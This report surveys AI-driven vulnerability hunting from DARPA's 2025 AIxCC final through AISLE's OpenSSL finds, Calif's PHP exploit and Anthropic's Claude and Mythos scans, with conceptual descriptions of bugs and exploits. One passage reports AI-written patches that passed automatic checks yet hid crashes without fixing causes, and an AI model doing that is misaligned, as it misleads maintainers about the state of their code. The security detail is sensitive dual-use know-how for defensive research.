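Each system received a project's source code, build instructions and, nearly always, at least one fuzzing harness. To prove a flaw, it had to submit an input that crashed the program or triggered a sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it misuses memory or breaks certain other rules. In the final, a patch earned up to six points and a proof up to two. Frequent mistakes reduced a team's score.

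Experts made the planted flaws by hand, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), a paper on the winning team's patching system. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study of the final by competitors and organisers, explains that most were new variations on historical bugs, because a language model might have memorised a published bug from its training data.

Real flaws earned no points in the semifinal. In the final, they could score if a harness could reach them and the system supplied a proof, according to the winning team's paper, *ATLANTIS* (2025). Several challenges contained no planted flaws and were included only so that systems could look for real ones. This is probably why one curl task was listed with "0 vulnerabilities". In *AIxCC curl details* (2025), curl's maintainer wondered whether that task was a trick question.

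### A missing value in SQLite, August 2024

The semifinal used five projects: Jenkins, the Linux kernel, Nginx, SQLite and Apache Tika (Openwall, 2024). Systems had four hours for each and $100 to spend on language models, according to Theori's *Winning the AIxCC Qualification Round*. They found 22 planted flaws and patched 15, DARPA (2024) reported, and seven teams went through to the final with $2 million each.

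The real bug was in SQLite's text-search module. The module accepts options as pairs, a name followed by a value, such as "case_sensitive" and 1. If the user left out the value, SQLite still read the next place in its list. That memory contained zeros, which SQLite treated as an address, so it tried to read from address zero and crashed.

Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, found the SQLite3 bug, although the team had not known that SQLite would be a target. In *Autonomously Uncovering and Fixing a Hidden Vulnerability in SQLite3*, the team conceded that human researchers might call the bug trivial. The team did not say which part of Atlantis found it.

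The organisers described the bug in *Crash in FTS5 Module* (AIxCC Reporting, 2024), posted on SQLite's public forum on 6 August. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day and included the fix in version 3.46.1. The bug later prompted Google's Big Sleep team to look for vulnerabilities in SQLite.

Atlantis had also written a patch, in about 15 minutes including tests, that checked whether the value was present. When Team Atlanta gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the crash details and a simple prompt, the model produced a shallow patch that only checked for address zero. In their own fix, SQLite's developers initially added unnecessary checks to two similar functions, then removed them and made the faulty function reject an odd number of arguments.

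### The August 2025 final

| | Semifinal | Final |
|---|---|---|
| Time per challenge | 4 hours | 12 hours for a whole codebase, 6 for a set of changes |
| Language-model budget per team | $100 per project | $50,000 in total |
| Planted flaws found | 22 of 59 (37%) | 54 of 63 (86%) |
| Planted flaws patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Real flaws found, by DARPA's count | 1 | 18 |

DARPA first announced that the final had 70 planted flaws, and CyberScoop reported that the systems found 77% of them and patched 61%. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) gives the corrected figures. It describes the corrected patch rate of 68% as a share of the flaws identified, but 68% is the share of all planted flaws that were patched. The systems patched 80% of the planted flaws they found.

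DARPA said the systems analysed "more than 54 million lines of code", but the 24 repositories that Zhang and colleagues list contain about 9.6 million. DARPA apparently counted code again each time it appeared in a new challenge. The network analyser Wireshark, with 4.9 million lines, was in seven challenges.

DARPA also put the average cost at about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, which can reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*, the slides from the award stage, defines a task as any successful submission: a proof, a patch, a verdict on someone else's bug report or a bundle linking these. The seven teams spent $359,000 on computing and language models, so $152 per task implies about 2,400 successful submissions, far more than the number of distinct flaws. One team's system, Lacrosse, sent over 1,200 proofs of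 the same planted flaw. Dividing the $359,000 by the 72 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted gives about $5,000 per flaw. This is a better figure to compare with a bounty, though it is a little unfair to any single system because the teams repeated one another's work. Neither figure includes two years of salaries.

The 86% success rate was measured on planted flaws, so the systems would not necessarily find 86% of real ones. Curl's maintainer called the flaws planted in curl "rather straight forward". Three were nearly identical crashes in invented network protocols, one of them named "totallyfineprotocl". He suspected that many current tools could find them, though he had not looked closely at the other projects. Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer on the challenges, without a language model, and it found 34 of the 63 planted flaws.

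### Eighteen real flaws, or 25, or 27

DARPA counted 18 flaws, six in C code and 12 in Java. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) reported that Ada Logics, the security firm that checked the finds, reproduced and confirmed 27 issues. Nobody has publicly reconciled the three figures. DARPA announced its count while the checking was still under way, and an "issue" may not always be a separate vulnerability. The count of 25 is the most useful because it comes with a list.

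| Project | Purpose | Real flaws | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| curl (C) | Transferring data | 3 | Buffer overflow, two other crashes |
| shadowsocks-libev (C) | Internet proxy | 3 | Integer overflows |
| Little CMS (C) | Colour management | 1 | Integer overflow |
| Mongoose (C) | Networking for devices | 1 | Memory leak |
| systemd (C) | Running Linux services | 1 | Deliberate abort |
| Wireshark (C) | Network analysis | 1 | Buffer overflow |
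| PDFBox (Java) | PDF files | 9 | Mainly exhausted stack or memory |
| POI (Java) | Microsoft Office files | 4 | Mainly exhausted memory |
| HertzBeat (Java) | Monitoring | 1 | Exhausted memory |
| Healthcare Data Harmonization (Java) | Medical records | 1 | Exhausted stack |

Most of these flaws look modest. The Java failures generally let a malicious file crash a program by making it run out of memory or recurse too deeply, but they do not let an attacker take it over. Such a crash matters much more for a server that processes strangers' documents than for a desktop tool. Integer overflows in C are often harmless unless the program uses the incorrect result for something important, such as a memory size. The buffer overflows in curl and Wireshark are the most likely to be serious. But sanitizer crash labels do not measure severity, and the list has no CVSS scores or CVE numbers.

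DARPA noted that maintainers had independently found and patched one of the six flaws in C. According to the award slides, it was the one in systemd.

The systems supplied 11 patches for real flaws by DARPA's count and 12 by the later count. All 11 were for Java, and the systems wrote three of them without first producing a proof. A patch that passes automatic tests may still be wrong. When Zhang and colleagues tried Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, on the planted flaws, experts rejected 38% of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Some of the rejected patches hid the crash without fixing its cause, and others changed what the program did. About 16% to 21% of the best contest systems' patches were wrong. It is unclear how many of the patches for real flaws were adopted by maintainers.

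Kudu Dynamics, a company that helped run the contest, coordinated disclosure with Ada Logics and OSTIF, a nonprofit that arranges security audits of open-source software. By February 2026 they had reported all the real flaws to maintainers, but some still had no fix. Curl's maintainer wrote in October 2025 that he was still waiting for details of some of the teams' scans.

### Combining fuzzers, program analysis and language models

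All seven finalists ran conventional fuzzers. Six also had language models produce starting inputs for the fuzzers, usually by writing a short Python script to generate them. This helps with strict formats such as spreadsheets, which are hard for fuzzers for the same reason SQL queries are.

Five teams built a second method of finding flaws, which did not depend on fuzzing. Typically, static analysis tools and language models picked out suspicious code, and further checks discarded weak candidates. An agent then tried to write an input that triggered the flaw, using a debugger or records of which lines had run. An agent's failed attempt could become a fuzzer's starting input, and in three systems the agents received data on which code the fuzzers had reached.

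The top three teams struck different balances.

- Atlantis ran many techniques side by side, on the theory that each would catch something the others missed. One of them, concolic fuzzing, solves a program's conditions mathematically to find inputs that take a new path. Eight separate agents wrote patches.
- Buttercup, from Trail of Bits, broke the work into fixed steps and used cheaper language models only where conventional tools fell short.
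- RoboDuck, from Theori, relied most on agents. Theori (2025) described a complete pipeline for proving flaws without fuzzing, although the system ran fuzzers as well.

Language models seem to have helped find flaws that fuzzing alone missed. Six of the systems each found between 7 and 16 planted flaws that Zhang and colleagues' fuzzer missed. There were 22 such flaws in all, 15 of them in challenges where the system received a diff that showed where to look. Three of those systems were little more than basic fuzzing plus language models, so the additional finds were probably due to the models. The advantage was greatest in Java, where the fuzzer alone found only 4 of 23 flaws.

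The scores are a poor measure of which design was best. Atlantis won with 392.8 points to Buttercup's 219.4, largely because it kept working. Buttercup and RoboDuck both stalled partway through, probably after Wireshark's compiled harnesses filled about a terabyte of disk space. Team Atlanta called balancing innovation with stability its greatest challenge.

### One SQLite flaw, step by step

The contest's records do not show which component found each real flaw in the final, because teams chose what activity data to send to the organisers. The most detailed account of a real find is Theori's *Inside the brain of a hacking robot* (2025), which follows a flaw in zipfile, an extension that lets SQLite read and write zip archives. The find comes from a practice round, in which organisers gave the teams a version of SQLite and a harness that could run any query.

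1. **Suspicion.** RoboDuck produced a low-confidence report about the zipfile code. Theori did not say where this one came from. The system gets such reports both from language models reading the code and from Infer, a static analysis tool.
2. **Analysis.** An agent read the surrounding code, judged the report to be correct and added details about how to reach the flaw. Theori considered this step crucial.
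3. **Proof.** Three copies of another agent raced to write a query that would trigger the flaw. When one succeeded, the system stopped the other two.
4. **Confirmation.** The sanitizer reported that SQLite had written just past the end of a 65,656-byte block of memory.
5. **Patching.** RoboDuck had already drafted a patch, since speed earned points. The proof showed that the patch was incomplete, so the system wrote another.

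RoboDuck found a second flaw nearby, an out-of-bounds read that required a specially corrupted zip file inside a query. SQLite's developers fixed both on 5 August 2025. Neither is among the 25 flaws from the final. The crash report for the first flaw shows that the faulty code was in SQLite's command-line program, so applications that use only the core library were probably safe, as with Big Sleep's first SQLite bug.

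No fuzzer contributed to either proof. People supplied the harness, but the agents identified the flaws, so language models contributed much more here than they did to Google's OpenSSL find.

Theori chose these examples from more than 100 gigabytes of logs. Its agents had found many other ways to crash SQLite, most with no security impact, and the attempts on a project typically cost hundreds of dollars in total before staff picked out the interesting ones. A single figure can therefore mislead. For example, RoboDuck proved an integer overflow in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP in 40 minutes for $4.25, starting from a one-line warning by Infer. But it had noticed the same bug in several earlier runs and had rarely triggered it. FreeRDP's developers had already fixed the bug by then, after the organisers copied the code.

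### The human work around the run

The organisers chose target software that was important to infrastructure or health care, and added projects to OSS-Fuzz where necessary. This helped the systems a lot by giving them code that already compiled and a total of 301 harnesses. Five challenges without harnesses did not count towards the scores.

The systems had few hints about the real flaws. At least 13 of the 25 came from challenges that covered a whole codebase, with no diff to narrow the search. But the teams had put a good deal of general expertise into the systems beforehand. Team Atlanta turned its members' code-auditing habits into structured prompts, four teams gave their agents advice on particular types of flaw, and five collected useful fuzzing inputs from public sources. Three unscored rounds before the final let everyone fix problems.

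The number of candidates the systems considered before arriving at the 25 real flaws is unknown. The systems made 1.9 million queries to language models, but most of these concerned patches or planted flaws. Selective reporting is less of a concern than with a company's announcement, because the organisers recorded every submission and published the results of all seven teams, including those whose systems broke down. Every team found at least one real flaw.

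During the run, the systems themselves separated real flaws from false reports, mainly by checking for a reproducible crash. Afterwards, the organisers reviewed patches by hand, and Ada Logics needed several rounds of testing, with help from the teams, before it was satisfied that every issue it reported was real. People also handled the reports to maintainers, although the systems had produced the proofs.

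The final is therefore unusually clean evidence that the systems could work autonomously from receiving a buildable project to producing a proof. It does not show that they could choose a worthwhile target, prepare it for testing or judge whether a crash mattered. Like fuzzing, the contest also favoured flaws that cause a crash over flaws in logic.

### Finds by the released systems

DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open source, and all seven did. But more than six months later, Chin, Kim and colleagues (2026) found in *OSS-CRS* that they were still "largely unusable outside their original teams". The systems relied on a cloud setup that the organisers had shut down after the final. Atlantis needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage, but later versions of Buttercup, RoboDuck and the fourth-placed system, FuzzingBrain, could run on a single machine.

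Chin and colleagues built a framework for running the contest's systems locally with limits on spending. Most of them were at Georgia Tech, one of the institutions behind Team Atlanta. They adapted Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, to the framework and ran it on eight OSS-Fuzz projects, where it found ten previously unknown bugs, three of them high severity. All eight projects already had working builds and harnesses, which were the most useful preparation the contest had provided.

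FuzzingBrain's system found six real flaws in the final. Since the contest, the team has reported 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, including the printing system CUPS and Ghidra, a tool for analyzing compiled programs. Maintainers have confirmed 43 and patched 36. These later findings show that the system can find bugs outside the projects chosen for the contest, but they are weaker evidence that it can work autonomously, because the ban on human help ended with the contest.

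## Startups and independent researchers in open-source code, 2025 to 2026

Nobody logs every attempt in ordinary bug hunting the way DARPA's organisers did in their contest, so outsiders rely on what finders and maintainers choose to publish. The published accounts of three cases from autumn 2025 to spring 2026 differ widely. Joshua Rogers, an independent researcher, sent hundreds of suspected bugs to the data-transfer program curl. The startup AISLE found all 12 flaws that OpenSSL fixed in one release. The security company Calif published a series of finds that it credited to both AI models and its own specialists.

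### Five scanners on trial

Rogers works in security for a cryptocurrency firm. In 2025, he was looking for a tool to help with code reviews and signed up for free trials of commercial scanners that use language models to read source code.

Rogers's *Hacking with AI SASTs* compares five of these scanners (SAST stands for static application security testing). On a set of deliberately vulnerable programs, ZeroPath found nearly every flaw, Almanax found 85% and Corgea 80%, while Gecko and Amplify found almost nothing. About half of Corgea's reports were false positives.

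As far as Rogers could tell, the scanners first index the code. They then look for suspicious places, either by matching loose patterns or by asking a model about one function or file at a time. Further checks remove false alarms and duplicates.

He would scan a project twice, because the results changed from run to run, and then add an instruction to report serious bugs whether or not they affected security, as well as places where the code did not do what the programmer seemed to have intended. That instruction probably helps explain why most of what he later sent to curl was not about security.

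Rogers also reported a failure that a vendor would have little reason to publish. He had previously found an endless loop by hand in image-size, a JavaScript package with 14.5 million downloads a week. None of the scanners detected it, even after he wrote a rule describing that kind of loop.

### More than 400 suspected bugs in curl

In mid-September 2025, Rogers reported a memory error in curl's support for Kerberos logins over FTP, an old file-transfer protocol. Stenberg (2025), curl's lead developer, wrote in *A new breed of analyzers* that the report was accurate but did not lead to a CVE, because the surrounding code was too broken for anyone to reach the flaw. The curl developers removed the feature.

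Rogers checked his early reports himself. In a podcast interview with Bressers (2025), he said he had asked ChatGPT to explain findings he did not understand and to write tests for some of them. He also reworked every patch the tools suggested before sending it. He had hesitated to approach curl because the project publicly shamed people who sent worthless AI reports. According to Elektroniktidningen's *AI slop?*, he worried about a "0.001% chance" of being wrong.

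After about 15 reports on unrelated parts of the program, Stenberg asked where they were coming from. When Rogers explained, Stenberg asked for the unreviewed results and offered to sort them himself, since he knew the code much better.

Rogers sent three lists of suspected issues, the first with more than 200, the second with 47 and the third with 158. Stenberg and another developer worked through the first list in a couple of days, and it led to about 50 fixes. By 21 October, ZeroPath (2025) put the total number of fixes at nearly 170. In *Retrospective*, Rogers attributed about 98% of the fixed bugs to ZeroPath's scanner.

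Rogers also relayed Stenberg's estimate that about 20% of ZeroPath's findings were false positives. If the same rate applied to the first list, more than half of its entries were not false positives but still did not merit a fix. Stenberg described many of them as minor issues that the maintainers did not think worth their time or did not quite agree with.

Very few of the bugs were security flaws. Stenberg thought there "could be one or two" when he first announced the finds on Mastodon, in a post reproduced in Willison's *Daniel Stenberg's note on AI assisted curl bug reports*. None of the first 50 fixes concerned a critical flaw, and ZeroPath's announcement mentions no CVEs. Most of the bugs were small memory leaks, mixed-up variables and similar mistakes.

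A few did affect security. Mail servers send a keyword to indicate that they support encryption, and the standard allows any mix of capitals and lower case. curl's check was case-sensitive, so if a server sent the keyword in lower case, curl might send mail without encryption. The scanner had to compare the code with the standard to find this bug.

### Why curl's maintainer welcomed the lists

The curl project already ran six other analysis tools continuously, including CodeQL and OSS-Fuzz, and fixed everything they reported, so Stenberg was surprised that another tool flagged more than 200 new suspected problems.

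His main explanation was that the AI scanner could read all the source code without building it. A conventional analyser needs a working build, and developers can build curl in too many combinations for different systems and libraries for anyone to check them all this way. The scanner could also compare the code with its comments, although outdated comments could cause errors.

Few of the reports were obvious false alarms, and even the reports Stenberg rejected often contained some insight. He gave Rogers part of the credit, calling the combination "a good tool in the hands of a competent person".

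Stenberg still considered the tools "more evolution than revolution". curl's developers normally fix several hundred bugs per release, so 170 more was a lot of work but not an extraordinary amount. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (Stenberg, 2026) reports that by May 2026, AI tools including ZeroPath, AISLE's analyser and OpenAI's Codex Security had led to between 200 and 300 fixes in curl and "probably a dozen or more" CVEs. That is roughly one vulnerability for every 20 fixes.

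### Twelve OpenSSL flaws in one release

AISLE's founder and chief scientist, Stanislav Fort, reported another curl flaw while Stenberg was working through Rogers's first list, and the curl project confirmed it as a vulnerability. AISLE, which the AI company Cohere acquired in November 2026, is best known for its work on OpenSSL, where Google's AI-written harness had exposed CVE-2024-9143. AISLE began analysing OpenSSL in August 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Autonomous System Uncovers Long-Standing OpenSSL Flaws*.

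By late October 2025, OpenSSL had four CVEs with 2025 numbers, and AISLE had found three of them (Fort, 2025, *AISLE Discovers Three of the Four OpenSSL Vulnerabilities of 2025*). On 27 January 2026, OpenSSL published 12 more flaws. OpenSSL's *Vulnerabilities 3.6* credits AISLE researchers with all 12, and also credits Hamza of Metadust with one of them. Ten of the 12 have 2025 numbers, so by AISLE's count, it found 13 of the 14 OpenSSL CVEs assigned that year.

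The most serious of the 12, CVE-2025-15467, closely resembles the photo viewer's caption bug. OpenSSL can read CMS, a standard format for signed and encrypted messages, which is used in secure email. Some of these messages include an initialisation vector, a value that makes each encryption come out differently. OpenSSL copied this value into a fixed-size space on the stack without checking its length.

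The copying took place before OpenSSL checked whether the message was authentic, so an attacker did not need a key. An attacker could crash the program or, depending on the system's defences, run code remotely. The OpenSSL project rated the flaw high severity, and the US standards agency NIST scored it 9.8 out of 10. Programs that open these messages from strangers, such as those that handle encrypted email, are at risk.

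OpenSSL rated one other flaw moderate and the remaining ten low.

| OpenSSL's rating | Flaws | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | An encrypted message overflows the stack, causing a crash or possibly remote code execution |
| Moderate | 1 | A malicious key file overflows the stack, with similar effects |
| Low | 5 | OpenSSL follows an invalid memory address and crashes |
| Low | 2 | OpenSSL writes outside the memory it set aside, which usually causes a crash |
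| Low | 2 | Part of the data goes without the expected cryptographic protection |
| Low | 1 | A connection makes OpenSSL use too much memory |

The moderate-severity flaw has almost the same potential effect as the high-severity one. OpenSSL rated it lower because it involves PKCS#12 files, which usually hold a user's own private keys and which applications rarely accept from strangers.

Fuzzers tend to miss flaws like the two that left data unprotected. One was in a command for signing files. With certain signature types, it read only the first 16 megabytes of a file and then reported success. Someone could alter the rest of the file, and the same command would still accept the signature.

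AISLE emphasised the age of the 12 OpenSSL vulnerabilities it found, three of which date from 1998 to 2000. But four do not affect OpenSSL 3.0 or earlier versions, so the search also found mistakes in fairly recent code.

### AISLE's account of its own work

AISLE describes its analyser as autonomous. In a passage quoted in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, by the security writer Schneier (2026), the company says its AI system originally discovered all 12 flaws and proposed the patches that OpenSSL accepted in five cases. The passage does not explain what AISLE's staff did or give figures for candidates, false positives or rejected reports.

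OpenSSL's list names four AISLE researchers as finders and never names a system. It credits them with five of the 12 fixes, one of which they wrote with someone else. Other people wrote the remaining seven, including the fix for the high-severity flaw. The credits do not contradict AISLE's claim of autonomy, since a company may prefer to put its staff's names on an advisory, but they do not support it either.

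It is unclear how many of AISLE's reports to OpenSSL were wrong, or how many other projects it searched without finding anything. Rogers had not tested AISLE's product, so his comparison does not help. The best outside evidence comes from curl, which received about 20 possible issues from Fort in autumn 2025. Stenberg said that few of the issues on Fort's and Rogers's lists were obvious false positives.

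However, AISLE could not easily have picked a flattering sample of OpenSSL flaws, because the project's public list includes flaws found by anyone, so readers can see AISLE's share of each release. Fort reported in *AISLE Discovers 20 OpenSSL Zero-Days in 6 Months* that the company found five of the seven flaws in April 2026, after finding three of four and then 12 of 12 in earlier releases. Three strong results in a row are unlikely to be luck. Anthropic independently found one of the April flaws, which suggests that AISLE's system was not the only one that could find such flaws.

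### Calif's Month of AI-Discovered Bugs

Calif began its *MAD Bugs* series (short for Month of AI-Discovered Bugs) in spring 2026, promising to "pair frontier models with human expertise and publish whatever falls out". The series ran longer than a month, and Calif was still adding entries in July.

*Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP* (Ryan A., 2026) concerns unserialize, a function in the PHP programming language that turns stored text back into data. The text can refer back to earlier values in it, so PHP keeps a table of where each value is in memory. Some objects run their own code while PHP rebuilds them, and that code may call unserialize again. PHP normally sets a lock so that the second call gets its own table.

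The code for one type of object, introduced in 2005, never sets the lock, so both calls share a table. If the object then grows, PHP may move its contents and release the old memory, but the table still contains the old address. A later reference to one of those values causes a use-after-free.

Calif explained in some detail who did what:

- **Choosing the target.** People chose unserialize, where researchers had been finding bugs of this kind since 2007.
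- **Preparing the search.** People gave Anthropic's Claude about 20 old advisories, and Claude turned them into a catalogue of bug types and search patterns.
- **Finding the flaw.** Claude used the catalogue to search PHP 8.5.5, then the latest release, and flagged the missing lock.
- **Writing the exploits.** People supplied old exploits and steered the overall strategy. Claude wrote two new exploits.
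- **Checking and publishing.** Calif's staff tested the exploits from start to finish. Claude wrote the technical article, which they otherwise published as it was.

This was variant analysis with a substantial hint. Calif describes the flaw as essentially a 2015 bug that survived because earlier fixes dealt with individual cases and missed this one. Before searching PHP 8.5.5, Calif tested the catalogue on an old version of PHP, and Claude found all 12 flaws from a set of past advisories. That test was probably too easy, because the advisories used to build the catalogue seem to have covered some of the same flaws. Calif did not report how many false alarms the PHP 8.5.5 search produced.

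The practical danger is limited. The first exploit lets an attacker who can already run PHP code on the machine get around settings that block certain functions. The second works over a network, but only against an application that contains an unusual kind of class. Calif wrote such a class for its demonstration and had not found one in real software.

Calif's article does not mention a report to PHP's developers or a fix. In 2017 the PHP project decided to stop treating memory bugs in unserialize as security vulnerabilities, reasoning that applications should never pass it untrusted data. Under that policy, this bug may not count as a security vulnerability.

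### How far to trust each account

Accounts differ on who noticed that the code around the Kerberos bug in curl was broken. ZeroPath wrote that its scanner had found the flaw and had also identified the surrounding code as broken. Rogers credited the scanner with both in his review, but in his interview with Bressers he recalled that "we realized" the code was broken while he and Stenberg were working through the report. Stenberg did not say who had noticed, but he explained that nobody could reach the flaw because the code was broken.

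ZeroPath also quoted only the praise from Stenberg's Mastodon post. The post described "mostly smaller bugs", possibly including one or two security flaws, and then called them "actually truly awesome findings".

Rogers's write-ups are the most useful on how the tools behave, because he described products that failed and explained who sorted the results. However, his tests were informal, and he had a possible financial interest. None of the companies had paid him, but he wrote that he would gladly accept money to find bugs with their tools and advertise the fact.

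Maintainers' advisories are the best evidence of severity. OpenSSL explains what an attacker would need and which versions are affected, and gives its reasons for most of the lower ratings, but it does not describe how AISLE found the flaws. Whether a flaw gets a CVE number also depends on the project's policy. OpenSSL assigned CVE numbers to crashes that it thought attackers were unlikely to cause, whereas PHP had decided not to assign them for memory errors in unserialize. Counting CVEs would therefore make AISLE's search look more productive than Calif's, partly because of the projects they chose.

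Calif's article gives the clearest account of how people and AI divided the work, although Claude wrote much of it. Calif also open-sourced its audit instructions, so other researchers can repeat the search. This partly makes up for the lack of confirmation from PHP's developers.

Critics object that vendors publish their successes to sell products. In its posts about OpenSSL, AISLE invites readers to see what its system can find in their own code, and ZeroPath ends its post about curl by offering a demonstration. Schneier wrote approvingly of AISLE's results, but one of his readers called them a "bogus" measure of success, arguing that the vulnerabilities left behind are what matter.

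In AISLE's favor, OpenSSL's developers confirmed the flaws and released fixes, and curl's maintainers did the same for the bugs they accepted. Stenberg's independence is slightly less clear now, because curl began using AISLE's tool in February 2026 and AISLE features his praise on a page for customers. But he has been willing to criticize another company that helped curl. In May he thanked Anthropic for a scan by its Mythos model and, in the same post, called the hype around the model "primarily marketing".

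Maintainers can confirm that a reported flaw is real, and they can disclose how many of a company's reports were wrong, as Stenberg did for ZeroPath, but only the company knows how many of its searches found nothing.

Accurate figures can mislead when a vendor chooses the comparison. In May 2026 ZeroPath published *ZeroPath Outperforms Mythos In Real World Test* (John Walker, 2026), which compared the nearly 170 fixes in curl with the single low-severity flaw that Mythos had found there. But the 170 fixes were for bugs of every kind, and the Mythos report had also described about 20 bugs. Mythos also searched the code after ZeroPath and other tools had helped clean it up, and Stenberg pointed out that the first tools had many more easy bugs to find.

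## Anthropic's mass searches of open-source code, 2026

In 2026 Anthropic began using its Claude models to search open-source software in bulk, whereas AISLE's best-known finds came from one encryption library and Calif picked its targets one at a time. Anthropic announced more than 500 high-severity flaws in February, and by late May it had scanned over 1,000 projects. The totals in its announcements are hard to compare because some are counts of suspected bugs and others are counts of confirmed bugs, reports or fixes.

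### Five hundred flaws in February

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, Carlini, Lucas and colleagues at the company described how they had used it to search for flaws. They put the model in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with the latest versions of open-source projects and ordinary tools such as debuggers and fuzzers. They did not tell it how to use the tools or build it a special harness like Google's Naptime.

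The team concentrated on memory-safety bugs because crashes and sanitizers make them easy to confirm. Claude removed duplicate crashes and ranked the rest. In the first round, Anthropic's staff then validated every flaw and wrote the patches by hand. They brought in outside researchers as the number of flaws grew. Axios' *Anthropic's new model is a pro at finding security flaws* (2026) reported that a person had validated each of the 500 flaws. Anthropic did not say how many projects it had searched or how many crashes it had discarded.

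One example was in Ghostscript, a program that processes PDF files. Claude tried fuzzing and then reading the code, but neither worked. It then searched the project's history, found a commit that fixed a security problem, and looked for other calls to the same function that lacked the fix. Claude chose this method, known as variant analysis, itself, whereas Google had assigned it to Big Sleep.

Another vulnerability was in CGIF, a library for GIF images. GIF compression builds a dictionary of repeated sequences and replaces each with a short code. CGIF set aside memory on the assumption that compressed data would always be smaller than the original. But the dictionary has a fixed size, and when it fills up, the compressor inserts an extra code to clear it. An image designed to fill the dictionary can therefore be larger after compression and overrun that memory. A fuzzer could run every line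 of this code without producing such an image.

By 20 February the developers of both projects had written fixes, according to a post in Openwall's mailing-list archive, but Ghostscript had not yet released a version containing its fix.

### Twenty-two flaws in Firefox

Anthropic chose the Firefox browser as a harder test. Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues (2026) first asked Opus 4.6 to reproduce old Firefox vulnerabilities, as they explained in *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*. It often succeeded, but its training data might have included descriptions of them. The researchers then asked it to find new ones, starting with the JavaScript engine, which runs code from every website a user visits.

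Claude reported a use-after-free in Firefox within 20 minutes. Three Anthropic researchers checked it before the team sent it to Mozilla, the browser's developer, with a patch written by Claude. While they were doing this, Claude found 50 more inputs that crashed the browser. Mozilla then encouraged the team to send everything in bulk without checking each crash, so Mozilla's staff took on much of the sorting.

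The search covered nearly 6,000 files in two weeks and led to 112 reports. Of these, 22 concerned vulnerabilities: 14 of high severity, seven moderate and one low, according to The Hacker News (2026). Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026) reported that Mozilla had fixed more than 100 bugs, including those unrelated to security. Anthropic later described all 112 reports as true positives. That is fair if it means the bugs were real, but only about one report in five concerned a vulnerability.

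### How the Mythos searches worked

On 7 April Anthropic announced a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it was too dangerous to release to the public. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave roughly 50 organisations, including Microsoft and Apple, access to the model so that they could fix their software first (Schneier on Security's *Mythos and Cybersecurity* (2026)).

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, described Anthropic's own search procedure.

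1. Staff set up a container, an isolated environment with no internet access, that holds a project's source code and a running copy of the program.
2. Claude rates each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it is to contain interesting bugs. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that interprets data from the internet might get a 5.
3. Many copies of the model start work in parallel, each on a different file, with the most promising files first. The prompt is a paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability.
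4. Each copy reads code, forms a theory and runs the program to test it. It then reports that it found nothing or submits a bug report with a proof of concept.
5. Another copy of Mythos judges whether the bug is real and interesting. This removes bugs that are technically valid but would affect almost nobody.
6. Professional reviewers check the most serious findings before Anthropic reports them.

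People chose the projects and built the containers, but Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos found almost all the flaws without further help. It was given a much smaller hint than o3 was in Heelan's test or Claude was in Calif's PHP search.

Anthropic also ran its models once on each of about 7,000 entry points in OSS-Fuzz projects. Opus 4.6 caused roughly 250 to 275 crashes in the two mildest of five categories, and Mythos caused 595. In ten cases Mythos took full control of the program's execution, the most severe category, which Opus 4.6 never reached. This test is better evidence of progress between models than the totals from Anthropic's campaigns, because the amount of searching was the same for both models.

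The gap was wider for exploits. Opus 4.6 had turned the Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000 in total. Both exploits needed a test setup without the browser's sandbox, which confines code from websites. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos, it succeeded 181 times. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws and Mozilla had already fixed them, although Schneier on Security described them as flaws that Mythos had found. The 181 successes include repeated attacks on the same flaws, so the number of different flaws exploited must be smaller.

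### Old bugs in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and FreeBSD

The flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, dates from 1998. It is in the code for TCP, the protocol that most internet traffic uses. When some data goes missing, the receiving computer can tell the sender which ranges of bytes have arrived, so the sender resends only the rest. OpenBSD keeps a list of the gaps.

The code checked the end of each range that the other computer reported receiving, but not the start. This was usually harmless, but a start value far outside the real range could overflow the calculation that compares positions, and the value would then register as both before the gap and after all the data so far. OpenBSD would delete the only gap on its list and try to attach a new one to the deleted entry. This made the system write to an invalid address and crash. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine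 over TCP could crash it repeatedly.

Mythos also found a 16-year-old flaw in how FFmpeg decodes H.264, a popular video format. FFmpeg records which section of a frame, called a slice, each block of pixels belongs to, and uses the number 65,535 as a sentinel value meaning "no slice". A malicious frame can contain so many slices that a real one gets that number. The decoder then treats a nonexistent block as part of the picture and writes outside its memory. Big Sleep's first SQLite bug also involved a mishandled sentinel value. Carlini and colleagues thought the FFmpeg flaw would be hard to exploit and did not consider it critical.

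CVE-2026-4747, in FreeBSD, is more dangerous because an attacker without an account could gain complete control of the machine. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new AI model finds and exploits zero-days across every major OS* described it as a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's NFS server, which shares files over a network. Anthropic's dashboard lists it as a high-severity stack overflow. Mythos wrote a working exploit for it without human help after the initial prompt, whereas Anthropic described only a crash for OpenBSD.

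### What a find costs

Anthropic made about 1,000 runs on OpenBSD, at a total cost of just under $20,000. The run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues warned that this figure makes sense only in hindsight, since nobody could have known which run would succeed.

The $20,000 spent on the runs that found the OpenBSD flaw also produced several dozen other findings, so attributing the whole amount to that flaw overstates its cost. If there were 40 findings, the average would be about $500 each, although the OpenBSD flaw was the most serious and some of the others may have been minor. The FFmpeg search took several hundred runs and cost roughly $10,000.

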